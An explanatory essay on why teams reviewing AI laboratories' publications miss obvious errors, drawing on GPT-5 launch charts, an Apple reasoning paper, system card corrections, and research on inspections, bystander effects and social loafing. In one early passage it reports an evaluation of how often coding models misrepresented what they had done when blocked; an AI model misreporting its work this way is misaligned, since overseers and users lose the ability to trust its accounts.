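# Why large teams reviewing AI outputs miss obvious errors

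## The question, and an example from a product launch

AI laboratories publish test scores, safety reports, research papers and launch slides about their own systems. Several people usually look at each document before it goes out, but obvious mistakes still get through. It is unclear whether the natural remedy, adding another reviewer, would help, because the extra reader might find what the others overlooked or might give everyone a reason to read less carefully.

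On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream. Five minutes in, the presenters showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out the same day that the bars did not match their labels. The bar for 52.8%, one of GPT-5's scores, was taller than the bar for 69.1%, the score of OpenAI's earlier model o3. The o3 bar was also the same height as the bar for 30.8%, GPT-4o's score. GPT-5's headline score was 74.9%, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, so it led o3 by less than six points, but the bars made the lead look much larger.

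A chart of "coding deception" appeared half an hour into the video. OpenAI had given its models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access, and measured how often a model misrepresented what it had done. The slide gave rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet GPT-5's bar was only about a third as tall as o3's. OpenAI later corrected the 50.0% to 16.5%, which fits the bar, as PC Gamer noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published on the day of the livestream, already listed a rate of 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. The wrong number made the new model look slightly more deceptive than the old one, so a deliberate trick is hard to believe, at least for this slide.

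Viewers on social media spotted the charts and The Verge picked up the story, according to Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "were working late and were very tired", in a reply quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. In another remark, reported in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, he said that staff had spoiled the bar charts "overnight" and had got the numbers wrong on a different slide, which matches the two faults. Altman also said the accompanying blog post was accurate, but Landymore and Tech.co both reported that OpenAI corrected the charts there too, which would mean there were errors outside the slides.

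OpenAI has not said how many people reviewed the final slides, or whether anybody did, so the launch may not be an example of a large team missing an error. Perhaps many people looked and each trusted the others to catch mistakes. Perhaps they carefully confirmed that the SWE-bench scores matched the test results, but never thought about the height of the bars. Or perhaps they approved correct slides and somebody rebuilt the charts after the review. Altman's "overnight" suggests a late change, though a few remarks on Reddit the day after a bumpy launch are weak evidence. Only the first explanation would show that reviewing in a group makes people careless.

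### A research paper, and some cases from 2026

Research papers from laboratories go wrong in much the same way. In June 2025 six researchers at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave these models four kinds of puzzle, made each kind harder step by step, and reported that accuracy collapses to nearly zero past a certain difficulty. In one puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For more than three pairs, the boat held three people.

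The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three. Within the month, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that Apple's automatic scoring had marked models as failures for not solving these impossible puzzles.

The fact had been in print for seven years. Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018) contains a proof for the older version of the puzzle, in which missionaries and cannibals cross together and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries wherever there are any missionaries. The proof lists every permitted position and checks which ones legal moves connect. With four of each and a boat for two, there are 26 positions. The start is in one connected group of 11 and the finish is in another group of 11, with no legal move between them. Six of each gives 38 positions, which a short program can check immediately.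 The result also applies to Apple's version, because wherever there are agents, every actor present must have their own agent there. The actors therefore cannot outnumber the agents, and any solution for actors would also solve the puzzle for missionaries. A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), gives the general rule that a boat for four or more is always enough, while a boat for k people, where k is three or less, can manage at most 2k − 1 pairs, or five pairs when k = 3.

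The error spoiled part of the data, but it did less damage than one might think. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped every case above five pairs, explaining that the need for a bigger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They also pointed out that most models already fail at three pairs, where eleven moves are enough, and the error doesn't affect that observation.

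The paper has six authors, and the acknowledgments in the revised version name seven other people who gave feedback and support. Far fewer than thirteen people may have read the river-crossing section and missed the error, because co-authors divide up the work and the acknowledgments don't show who read that section, or whether they read it before the first version went out.

A reviewer can also add an error, as happened with Lawsen's comment. An early draft, written by the AI model Claude Opus, assumed that the length of a model's answer grows in proportion to the number of moves. A person who read the draft before publication suggested a different assumption, and Lawsen adopted it. Other commenters objected that models do not answer that way, and the text went back to something close to the original.

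Laboratories' change records show some smaller errors from 2026. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation that it had credited to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. It also fixed two typos in model names and updated its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and by 11 June the company had replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. The April card is about 245 pages long, and whether a few errors are a very good record or a mediocre one depends on how many the reviewers had already removed.

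OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a less clear case. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The model's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% at first, 2% by that evening, and 4.2% again a day later. OpenAI told Forlini that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that results vary with the exact test set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suggested that companies may re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers. At OpenAI, separate teams calculate their own figures and pass them to a central team, which publishes them. Each team may have relied on another to check the figures, but there is no evidence that this happened, and the case does not prove a failure of review.

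### What makes an error obvious

An obvious error is one that a competent person finds quickly once told where to look. The GPT-5 bars qualify, since comparing two bars with two numbers takes a few seconds. So does the impossible river crossing, for anyone who can write a short program or search the literature. The misattributed quotation qualifies for someone inside Anthropic who can look up the original conversation, but hardly for an outside reader. Astra's hallucination rate does not qualify, because someone who sees both 4.2% and 2% can't tell which is right without knowing how OpenAI ran the test.

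The phrase "once told where to look" matters in that definition because most people who have seen the GPT-5 chart saw it on its own, in a post that said something was wrong with it. A reviewer before the launch would have had a whole presentation, most of it fine, and no such hint. After we learn an answer, we overestimate how easily we would have found it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A large audience makes this worse, because it makes the mistake look like one that everybody could see. If only one viewer in a thousand notices a bad chart, an audience of 100,000 still contains about a hundred people who notice, and their complaints appear within minutes.

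None of that excuses the chart, but it does mean that asking "how could they have missed it?" is a poor way to estimate how likely a single careful reviewer was to catch the error.

### What "several people reviewed it" can mean

Large teams review AI outputs in very different ways. Reviewers may work in parallel, each reading the same draft without seeing the others' comments. They may work in sequence, each knowing that the previous reviewer approved the draft. Or they may go through it together in a meeting, where one person's remark steers what everyone looks at next and silence can be mistaken for agreement.

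It also matters whom the author asks. A group request goes to a team, and any member can take it up. A named reviewer is someone the author or a manager has assigned to do the review. Either can be combined with any of the arrangements above. For example, an author might name three people to read in parallel, or post a draft to a channel of forty colleagues and get comments one after another from whoever responds.

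Real procedures tend to be mixtures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a web copy of the June system card, describes how the company updates its assessment of a model's risks. Subject experts write up their findings, the company asks for internal feedback, and the material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination. The sequence ends with one clearly responsible person, but it is unclear from the description whether the feedback comes from named reviewers or from a group request. The officer also judges what the model's abilities mean for its risks, and could do that very well without noticing that a figure has the wrong model name on it.

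### Measuring what reviewers catch

Published errors are a poor guide to how well review works, because they include only the errors that reviewers missed. Suppose one laboratory's drafts contain 100 errors and its reviewers catch 98, while another's contain four and its reviewers catch two. Both laboratories publish two errors and look equally sloppy, but the first has a detection rate of 98% and the second 50%. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer, or a team as a whole, finds.

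Laboratories presumably put the most reviewers on their most prominent documents, such as showcase papers (papers, reports or presentations that display what a laboratory's system can do). Outsiders also check those documents most closely, so a list of famous mistakes would include many by large teams even if large teams were better at review. Counts of wrong answers in AI benchmarks and invented citations in conference papers have a similar limitation, because they leave out the errors that reviewers caught.

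Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors, which a list of embarrassing launches can't provide. The cleanest way to know the total is to use seeded errors, which are mistakes that an experimenter deliberately places in a document to measure detection. If a document contains ten seeded errors and a reviewer finds three, that reviewer's detection rate is 30%. If a colleague finds four, including two that the first reviewer also found, together they have found five, or 50%. The method's weakness is that invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones people make by accident.

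People disagree about how a team's detection rate changes as it adds reviewers. Some think it rises, because each new reviewer has another chance to catch what the others overlooked. Others think shared responsibility makes each person check less carefully than they would alone, so a large team may do no better than one reviewer who knows the job is theirs. A third view is that reviewers all miss the same errors because they have similar training and look in similar places, so an extra person can add very little even when they work hard.

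## The view that more reviewers catch more errors

The best-known argument for adding reviewers comes from open-source software, where anyone can read a program's code and report mistakes. The programmer Eric Raymond studied how a large crowd of volunteers built the operating system Linux under Linus Torvalds, and concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law. His book chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also says that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will pin down almost every problem quickly, and somebody will see how to fix it. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

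In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) says he thinks many people searching at once will beat a smaller, more skilled group, at least for complicated bugs that show up in several ways. Each tester uses a "semi-random" part of what the program can do, so a bug that is nearly invisible to most of them may be obvious to the one person who happens to trigger it. For simple bugs, he gives more weight to skill and knowledge of the code. Searchers also hardly need to talk to each other, so a project can add a hundred of them without meetings taking up too much time.

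Some of this doesn't apply well to a launch presentation. Linux's contributors chose to take part because they used the software and cared about it, while a manager may add a reviewer who has no interest in the presentation. Linux users also ran the program on their own machines for their own purposes, but everyone who reviews a presentation sees the same slides.

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for each security flaw they report, offer a rough test of Raymond's idea. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of them. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but the total rose faster than the number of researchers who joined. That fits the theory that each newcomer brings different skills and finds things that others can't. However, buggy or well-paying programmes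 may simply attract more people. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many bugs remained. Bounty hunters are paid only if they find something, unlike most people who review a colleague's draft.

### Fagan's inspections

Software companies had a more orderly version of group review long before Linux. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a method he had used at IBM. An inspection team has a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder, and tester. Each member first studies the material alone, with a checklist of common errors. The team then meets, and one member talks through every piece of the program's logic at least once while the others look for errors. The moderator writes down each error, and nobody tries to solve it in the meeting. Afterwards the moderator makes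 sure every error is fixed. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan measured the detection rate, which he called error detection efficiency. At the insurer Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected a program of 4,439 statements and caught 82% of the errors ever found in it. Testing caught the rest, and no more appeared in six months of use. In another project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. These rates are impressive, though any errors that nobody noticed would lower them.

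It is less clear how much the number of inspectors contributed, because Fagan did not compare a team of four with one person who did the same preparation and checked every line against the same checklist. He compared inspections with walk-throughs, looser group meetings led by the programmer who wrote the code. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing, so the procedure seems to have mattered as well as the presence of a group. Fagan thought four people made a good team and advised against artificially adding more. He also limited sessions to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that. An inspection by four people took a lot of time, 90 to 100 combined hours for systems programming.

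### The arithmetic of independent reviewers

A short formula gives the optimistic view in its cleanest form. Suppose each reviewer has probability p of finding a particular error. A reviewer then misses it with probability 1 − p. If misses are independent, so that one reviewer's overlooking the error makes it no more likely that another overlooks it, the probability that all n reviewers miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The team finds the error in every other case, so its detection rate is:

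1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, two reviewers both miss an error with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they find 51% of errors. Larger teams do better still:

| Reviewers | Team detection rate | Added by the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |
| 10 | 97% | 1 point |

The gains shrink because each new reviewer can add only the errors that all the earlier reviewers missed, and fewer of those remain each time. The second reviewer finds 30% of the remaining 70%, or 21% of all errors. The first nine reviewers leave only about 4% of the errors, and the tenth finds 30% of those, or about 1% of the total. A laboratory might reasonably stop at three or five reviewers even if it accepts that more reviewers catch more errors.

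Even a detection rate of 97% lets mistakes through fairly often. If ten such reviewers read a document containing ten errors, they have about a 75% chance of finding all ten (the unrounded detection rate raised to the tenth power), assuming that finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding another. About one such document in four would still go out with a mistake. An occasional embarrassing error from a large team therefore doesn't prove that the team was careless or that its members got in each other's way.

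### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if p stays the same as the team grows, and people who think shared responsibility lowers effort deny that it does. But p can also change for reasons unrelated to team size, such as the instructions reviewers receive. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing two deliberately planted vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Among those with no special instructions, 3% found one vulnerability and 21% found the other. Among those told to look for security problems, the figures were about 46% and 62%. For the harder vulnerability, it would take about twenty uninstructed reviewers to match one told to look for security problems, according to the formula.

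Reviewers may not realise how narrow their attention is. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security mattered. Only nine respondents mentioned security when asked what they focused on in code review, but 111 said they always considered it once the researchers brought it up. The detection rates in *Less is More* suggest that many reviewers don't look for security problems unless asked, though some respondents may have thought security too obvious to mention. Adding a fifth reviewer to a launch presentation may help less than asking one of the existing four to compare every bar with its label.

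The formula also holds only if reviewers miss errors independently. Four reviewers who each found 35% of errors independently would together find 82%, the same as Aetna's inspectors, but this match doesn't show that the inspectors' misses were independent. They found most errors during the meeting, where one person's question could help a colleague spot an error or draw everyone's attention away from one. And if some errors are hard for everyone to find, reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, so an extra reviewer will help less than the table suggests.

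Finally, somebody has to act when a reviewer reports a problem. Suppose the third reader comments that a chart looks wrong, but the author has forty other comments and never reads this one. Under the formula, the team has found the error, but the chart goes out anyway. Fagan's moderator had the job of preventing this.

### One flag or a majority

The formula counts an error as found if even one reviewer flags it. Under a majority vote, the reviewers who missed an error can overrule the one who saw it. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least two of them will notice it only 22% of the time, so a majority vote would do worse than one reviewer working alone. With five reviewers, the figure falls to 16%.

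Raymond is somewhat unclear on this point. He compares Linus's law to the finding that the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than that of one picked at random, which he calls the Delphi effect. Averaging works well when people estimate a quantity, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Someone who overlooks a bug hasn't made a guess that can offset anyone else's. In Raymond's own account of debugging, only one person needs to find the problem, which is the any-single-flag rule.

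That rule also produces false alarms. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of flagging a correct statement, and that these mistakes are also independent. The chance that at least one reviewer flags it is 23% with five reviewers and 40% with ten. In a document with 190 correct statements and ten wrong ones, five reviewers would find about eight of the ten errors and raise about 43 false alarms. Requiring a majority to flag a statement would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the real discoveries.

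How serious 43 false alarms are depends on how long each takes to check. The author can check in seconds whether a bar matches its number, but settling whether an experiment had the wrong design may take a week and a long argument. The any-single-flag rule therefore works especially well for obvious errors.

### Thirty developers and one web application

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand, to test how much individual reviewers find. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser), cross-site request forgery (a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend) and SQL injection (an attacker inserts database commands into an input).

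None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence against the developers than it seems, because finding all seven is a very demanding standard. Even if each developer had an independent 60% chance of finding each vulnerability, there would be a 43% chance that nobody found all seven.

More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more false vulnerabilities also tended to report more real ones. Thompson (2017) gives the correlation as 0.39 in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some people may flag more readily than others, so a manager who picks the reviewer with the most findings may also get the most false alarms.

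This is a decent argument for having several reviewers. If years of experience don't show who will do well, relying on one supposedly excellent reviewer is risky, and combining several people's lists reduces that risk. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding each vulnerability, and their misses were independent, ten reviewers would have an 82% chance of finding all seven between them, and it would take 14 to reach 95%. But the developers worked separately, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tried as hard had each known that 29 others were checking the same code.

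### Estimating the errors nobody found

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many errors a document contains. Fagan suggested estimating the number from a team's past results. If the team's inspections usually find half the errors, and today's inspection found ten, about ten probably remain. This only works for a team that has past results on similar material.

Capture-recapture estimation needs no track record. Biologists use it to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. Researchers at Bell Labs applied the method to software inspections, where the two batches are two reviewers' lists of errors.

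Suppose one reviewer lists 12 errors and another, working separately, lists 10, with six errors on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's 10 errors, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about 60% of all errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of errors on both, which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain.

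Laboratories could do this with almost any document, provided the reviewers make their lists before they talk to each other. It gives laboratories some idea of whether another reviewer is worth adding, which a count of comments alone doesn't.

But like the detection formula, the estimate assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, and it is too low when their misses overlap. Suppose a presentation has 40 errors, 20 in the text and 20 in the charts, and both reviewers read only the text. They could produce the same lists of 12 and 10 errors, with six in common. The estimate would still be 20, so the reviewers would seem to have found 80% of the errors instead of 40%. Milder overlap also lowers the estimate. If the two lists had eight errors in common instead of six, the estimated total would fall to 15, with only one error left to find. Close agreement between reviewers may mean that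 they have found nearly everything or that they are looking in the same places.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks the charts while the other reads the text, their lists will hardly overlap even if both do a good job, and the formula will give a large number of undiscovered errors. A team that divides up a document therefore can't use the overlap to estimate how many errors it missed, unless two people also check some of the same material.

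## The view that shared responsibility lowers effort

The formula for independent reviewers assumes that a person is as likely to find an error in a team of ten as alone. Research on emergencies gives some reason to doubt this. Psychologists have found that a person is less likely to act when others who could act are present, which they call the bystander effect. They usually attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act because others share the duty.

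The research began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the killing and that none had called the police. Manning and colleagues (2007) found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story had already inspired a famous experiment.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a small room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students couldn't tell what anyone else was doing. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. Some students thought only they could hear him, while others thought one or four other people could too.

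Of the students who thought they were alone, 85% left the room to report the seizure before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other bystander and 31% of those who thought there were four. Everyone in the first group reported it within six minutes, but only 62% of the last group ever did.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and the researchers thought they were still trying to decide what to do. Students who believed that others were listening said this had made no difference to them. If reviewers are equally bad at noticing the effect, a manager won't learn much by asking them whether having many co-reviewers made them less careful.

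### What happened to the victim's chances

The victim needed only one person to report the seizure. If bystanders act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it can be calculated with the same formula as a review team's detection rate.

| Bystanders | Each one reports the seizure | At least one reports it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

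Each person became much less likely to act, but the victim's chances of getting help hardly changed. The chances stayed this close partly by luck, since only 13 students were in the condition with four others. Four of the 13 reported the seizure in time. If three or five had done so, the last figure in the table would have been 73% or 91%.

Groups were slower to help, however. Darley and Latané did a similar calculation for each moment of the seizure and found that after 45 seconds a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped yet. That delay might matter to a launch team with a deadline the next morning.

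People in a large group can therefore each check less carefully without the group missing more errors. A manager might see individual reviewers put in less effort as the team grew, while the number of published errors stayed the same. That would still be a poor result, because the laboratory would be paying five people to catch no more errors than one would.

In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) examined whether a victim's chance of getting help fell as group size increased in older experiments, and found that the answer depended on whether bystanders could see or talk to each other. When bystanders were separated but knew about each other, victims got help from 82% of lone bystanders and an estimated 89% of groups, and larger groups tended to do better. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, group size had almost no correlation with the victim's chance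 of getting help, though in a simple comparison victims were more likely to get help from lone bystanders than from groups. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but if the pattern holds for review, people who read a draft separately should catch errors more often than people who watch each other not react to it.

### Later evidence

The effect on individuals has held up well. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, a 1981 review by Latané and Nida found that in 48 of 56 comparisons, people helped less when others were present. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% when others were present.

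In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, a reduction of that size would leave about 36% helping. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers. In some dangerous situations, bystanders did not reduce helping at all. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly, and that other bystanders can be useful if the helper might get hurt.

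In an earlier experiment by Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reported that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two real bystanders acted independently at those rates, the woman would get help 12% of the time against the small man and 64% against the large one. So two people can be much less likely than one to provide help, or clearly more likely, depending on how serious the problem looks. Many errors in a launch presentation look like minor oddities, if anyone notices them at all.

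However, reviewers usually know each other. *The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Crowther, 2008) found that being in a larger group made strangers less likely to intervene in a scene of street violence, but made friends more likely to. Shared responsibility may therefore lower effort less in a small team that works together every day than in a channel of forty people who barely know each other.

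Reviewing work is more like answering email than intervening in street violence. Stalder looked at three studies in which people asked for help by email or online. As the number of recipients grew, each recipient was less likely to answer, but the sender was more likely to get at least one answer. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), who ran one of these studies, point out that replying is a waste of time if someone else has already replied, so people prefer to answer when they think nobody else will. People who receive a group request for review have much the same reason to wait. Meta has tested a remedy on its own code reviews.

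The best evidence from real emergencies comes from street cameras. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from mild arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the recordings, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened.

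Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10. Starting from the average of 90.9% (odds of ten to one), ten more bystanders would raise the chance to about 96%. This makes it hard to believe that a crowd usually leaves a victim worse off. It doesn't refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. Their evidence is also observational, so crowded scenes might have differed from quiet ones in ways other than the number of people.

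### Why people in groups stay quiet

Diffusion of responsibility is one of three explanations that Latané and Nida gave for the bystander effect. The other two are that people may take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, and that they may worry about looking foolish in front of others. All three can keep people from speaking up in a review thread, though they work at different stages.

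Suppose an author posts a presentation to forty colleagues and asks for comments by five o'clock. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a colleague sees the other 39 names, assumes that somebody else has time to read it, and never opens the file, or skims it and leaves the numbers to whoever knows them best. An error goes unnoticed because nobody checked the presentation properly.

A colleague who is reassured by others' calm does open the file, and notices that a bar is the wrong height for its label. But three people have already approved the slide, so the colleague decides that the bars must show something else. Those three may have approved it for the same reason, or without looking at the chart. In that case, each approval makes the next reader more confident without adding any information about the bars.

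A reviewer who is fairly sure that the chart is wrong fears looking foolish if the objection is mistaken, because the thread includes the head of research and the person who made the slide. The reviewer therefore says nothing, or mentions the error privately to a friend, and the team misses it even though one person found it.

The seizure experiment mostly tested diffusion of responsibility, because the students couldn't see how anyone else reacted. Some feared overreacting, but so did some who thought they were alone. Stalder argues that diffusion alone may be too weak to cancel the advantage of having more people, which would explain why victims did better when bystanders couldn't see each other. If so, visible approvals on a review thread may do more harm than a long recipient list. Experiments on emergencies alone can't establish this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume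 that every reviewer who stays silent is lazy.

### Social loafing

The bystander experiments mostly measure whether someone acts at all. But a reviewer can also do the review and read less carefully than they would alone. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into joint work social loafing.

The oldest evidence comes from the 1880s, when Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men could pull. Psychologists relied on a second-hand account of his work until Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, described the original article. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) report that, on average, one man pulled with a force of 63 kg, three men with 160 kg (53 kg each) and eight men with 248 kg (31 kg each).

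Some of this loss comes from poor coordination, since eight men on one rope find it hard to pull at the same moment and in the same direction. Ingham and colleagues (1974) separated this from reduced effort by having assistants stand behind a blindfolded participant and pretend to pull. The participant was pulling alone, so coordination could not be a problem, but still pulled less hard when the supposed group grew from one to three. Adding more pretend pullers made little further difference.

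Latané, Williams and Harkins measured how loudly people shouted when they believed others were shouting with them. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones, so they couldn't tell whether others were really shouting. Those who thought one other person was shouting made 82% as much noise as they did alone, and those who thought five others were shouting made 74%.

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993) combined 78 studies in their meta-analysis *Social Loafing* and found that people put in less effort in groups than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. With this moderate effect, someone of average effort in a group would rank at about the 33rd percentile among people working alone. People loafed much less, or not at all, when others could evaluate their individual work, when the task mattered to them, when they worked with friends, or when they thought their own contribution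 was unique. People who expected their partners to do badly sometimes worked harder than they would have alone.

In review, it is often hard to tell how much effort each person made. A reviewer can write "looks good to me" after checking every number and finding nothing, or after opening the file for ten seconds. Counting comments mostly measures how many problems a reviewer reported, not how carefully they searched. It is easier to give a reviewer a task that nobody else can do. A statistician who is the only person able to check an analysis knows that nobody else will check it.

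Rope pulling and shouting are also questionable models for skilled work, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) argue that this made psychologists too pessimistic about group work. They review field studies and studies of imagined situations in which working in a group did not necessarily reduce effort and could increase it. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, combined research on effort gains and losses in one meta-analysis because both can happen in teams. Psychologists have also tested how well pairs of people detect errors, which is better evidence about reviewers than the shouting experiments.

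### The volunteer's dilemma

Even people who calculate perfectly can put in less effort when they share responsibility, so a psychological weakness need not be the cause. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but anyone who acts gives up some of that benefit. Each player would rather someone else acted, but would rather act than have nobody do so.

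Suppose someone asks n colleagues to check a chart. If at least one checks it, all n get a benefit b. Each person who checks it loses c in effort, where c is less than b. They decide at the same time, without talking, and each fails to check with the same probability q.

A colleague who checks the chart gets b − c for certain. A colleague who doesn't check gets b unless none of the other n − 1 colleagues checks, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The expected payoff from not checking is therefore b × (1 − q^(n−1)).

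If checking paid better, everyone would check, and then each would do better by leaving it to the others. If it paid worse, nobody would check, and then each would do better by checking. So for everyone to follow the same strategy, the two payoffs must be equal:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person fails to check with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chart goes unchecked only if all n people fail to check it, which has probability q^n, or:

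(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If checking costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, c/b is 0.1 and the results are:

| People | Each person checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

A person who knows they are alone always checks, because the benefit is larger than the cost. With more people, the chance that nobody checks rises towards 10%. This is worse than what Darley and Latané found, because here the group itself becomes less reliable. A colleague is only willing to check if there is a 10% chance that none of the others will. That figure stays the same however many others there are, but each colleague becomes less likely to check as the group grows, so the chance that nobody checks rises.

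The game has other solutions, in which one particular person always checks the chart and the rest never do. Nobody then has a reason to change, and the chart always gets checked with the least possible effort. But people can't easily agree on who that person is without talking. Naming a reviewer solves this, at least in theory, because the reviewer knows that nobody else will check.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same cost and benefit, knows how many others there are, and cares only about their own payoff, without feeling guilty or enjoying being helpful. Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer, and larger groups can be more likely to succeed if the cost is low enough. This version may suit review better, because objecting to a chart is probably easier when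 two colleagues object as well.

In experiments, large groups do better than Diekmann's equal-strategy solution predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the game once for real money. A volunteer secured €10 for everyone in the group but paid either €5 or €8. When volunteering cost €5, 31% of people volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of 15 and 21% in a group of 103. The theory predicts about a 50% chance that a group of 103 gets no volunteer, but every group of 15 or more got at least one, while only 67% of the groups of three did. There was only one group of 103, but about 22 of its members volunteered when one would have been enough.

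The prediction that larger groups get a volunteer less often also seems to fail when people play repeatedly. Goeree and colleagues (2017), as Kopányi-Peuker describes, ran 20 rounds with groups of two to 12 and found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but the groups got a volunteer more often. A theoretical model that allows for enough random error in people's choices produces the same pattern. The main cost in a large group may then be duplication. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each for something that one of them could have provided.

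Shared responsibility can also delay action. Babcock and colleagues (2017) gave groups of three two minutes in which any one member could make an investment that helped everyone. Someone invested in about 84% of groups, but in roughly two thirds of those cases only at the last moment. Reviewers who wait like this to check a launch presentation may find the error too late to fix it properly.

### When one helper is not enough

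Evidence that somebody in a crowd usually helps only partly applies to review. It applies when several people have noticed a wrong chart and one of them has to say so, just as only one person needs to report a seizure and a second report adds almost nothing. Finding the errors in the first place is different, because people have to search a long system card for hours and one reader will probably miss a lot.

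Suppose a document needs at least three careful readers, and five people receive it. If each has a 31% chance of reading it carefully, as with the five bystanders, there is an 84% chance that at least one will, but only an 18% chance that at least three will. If each had an 85% chance, as with the lone bystander, the chance of at least three careful readers would be 97%.

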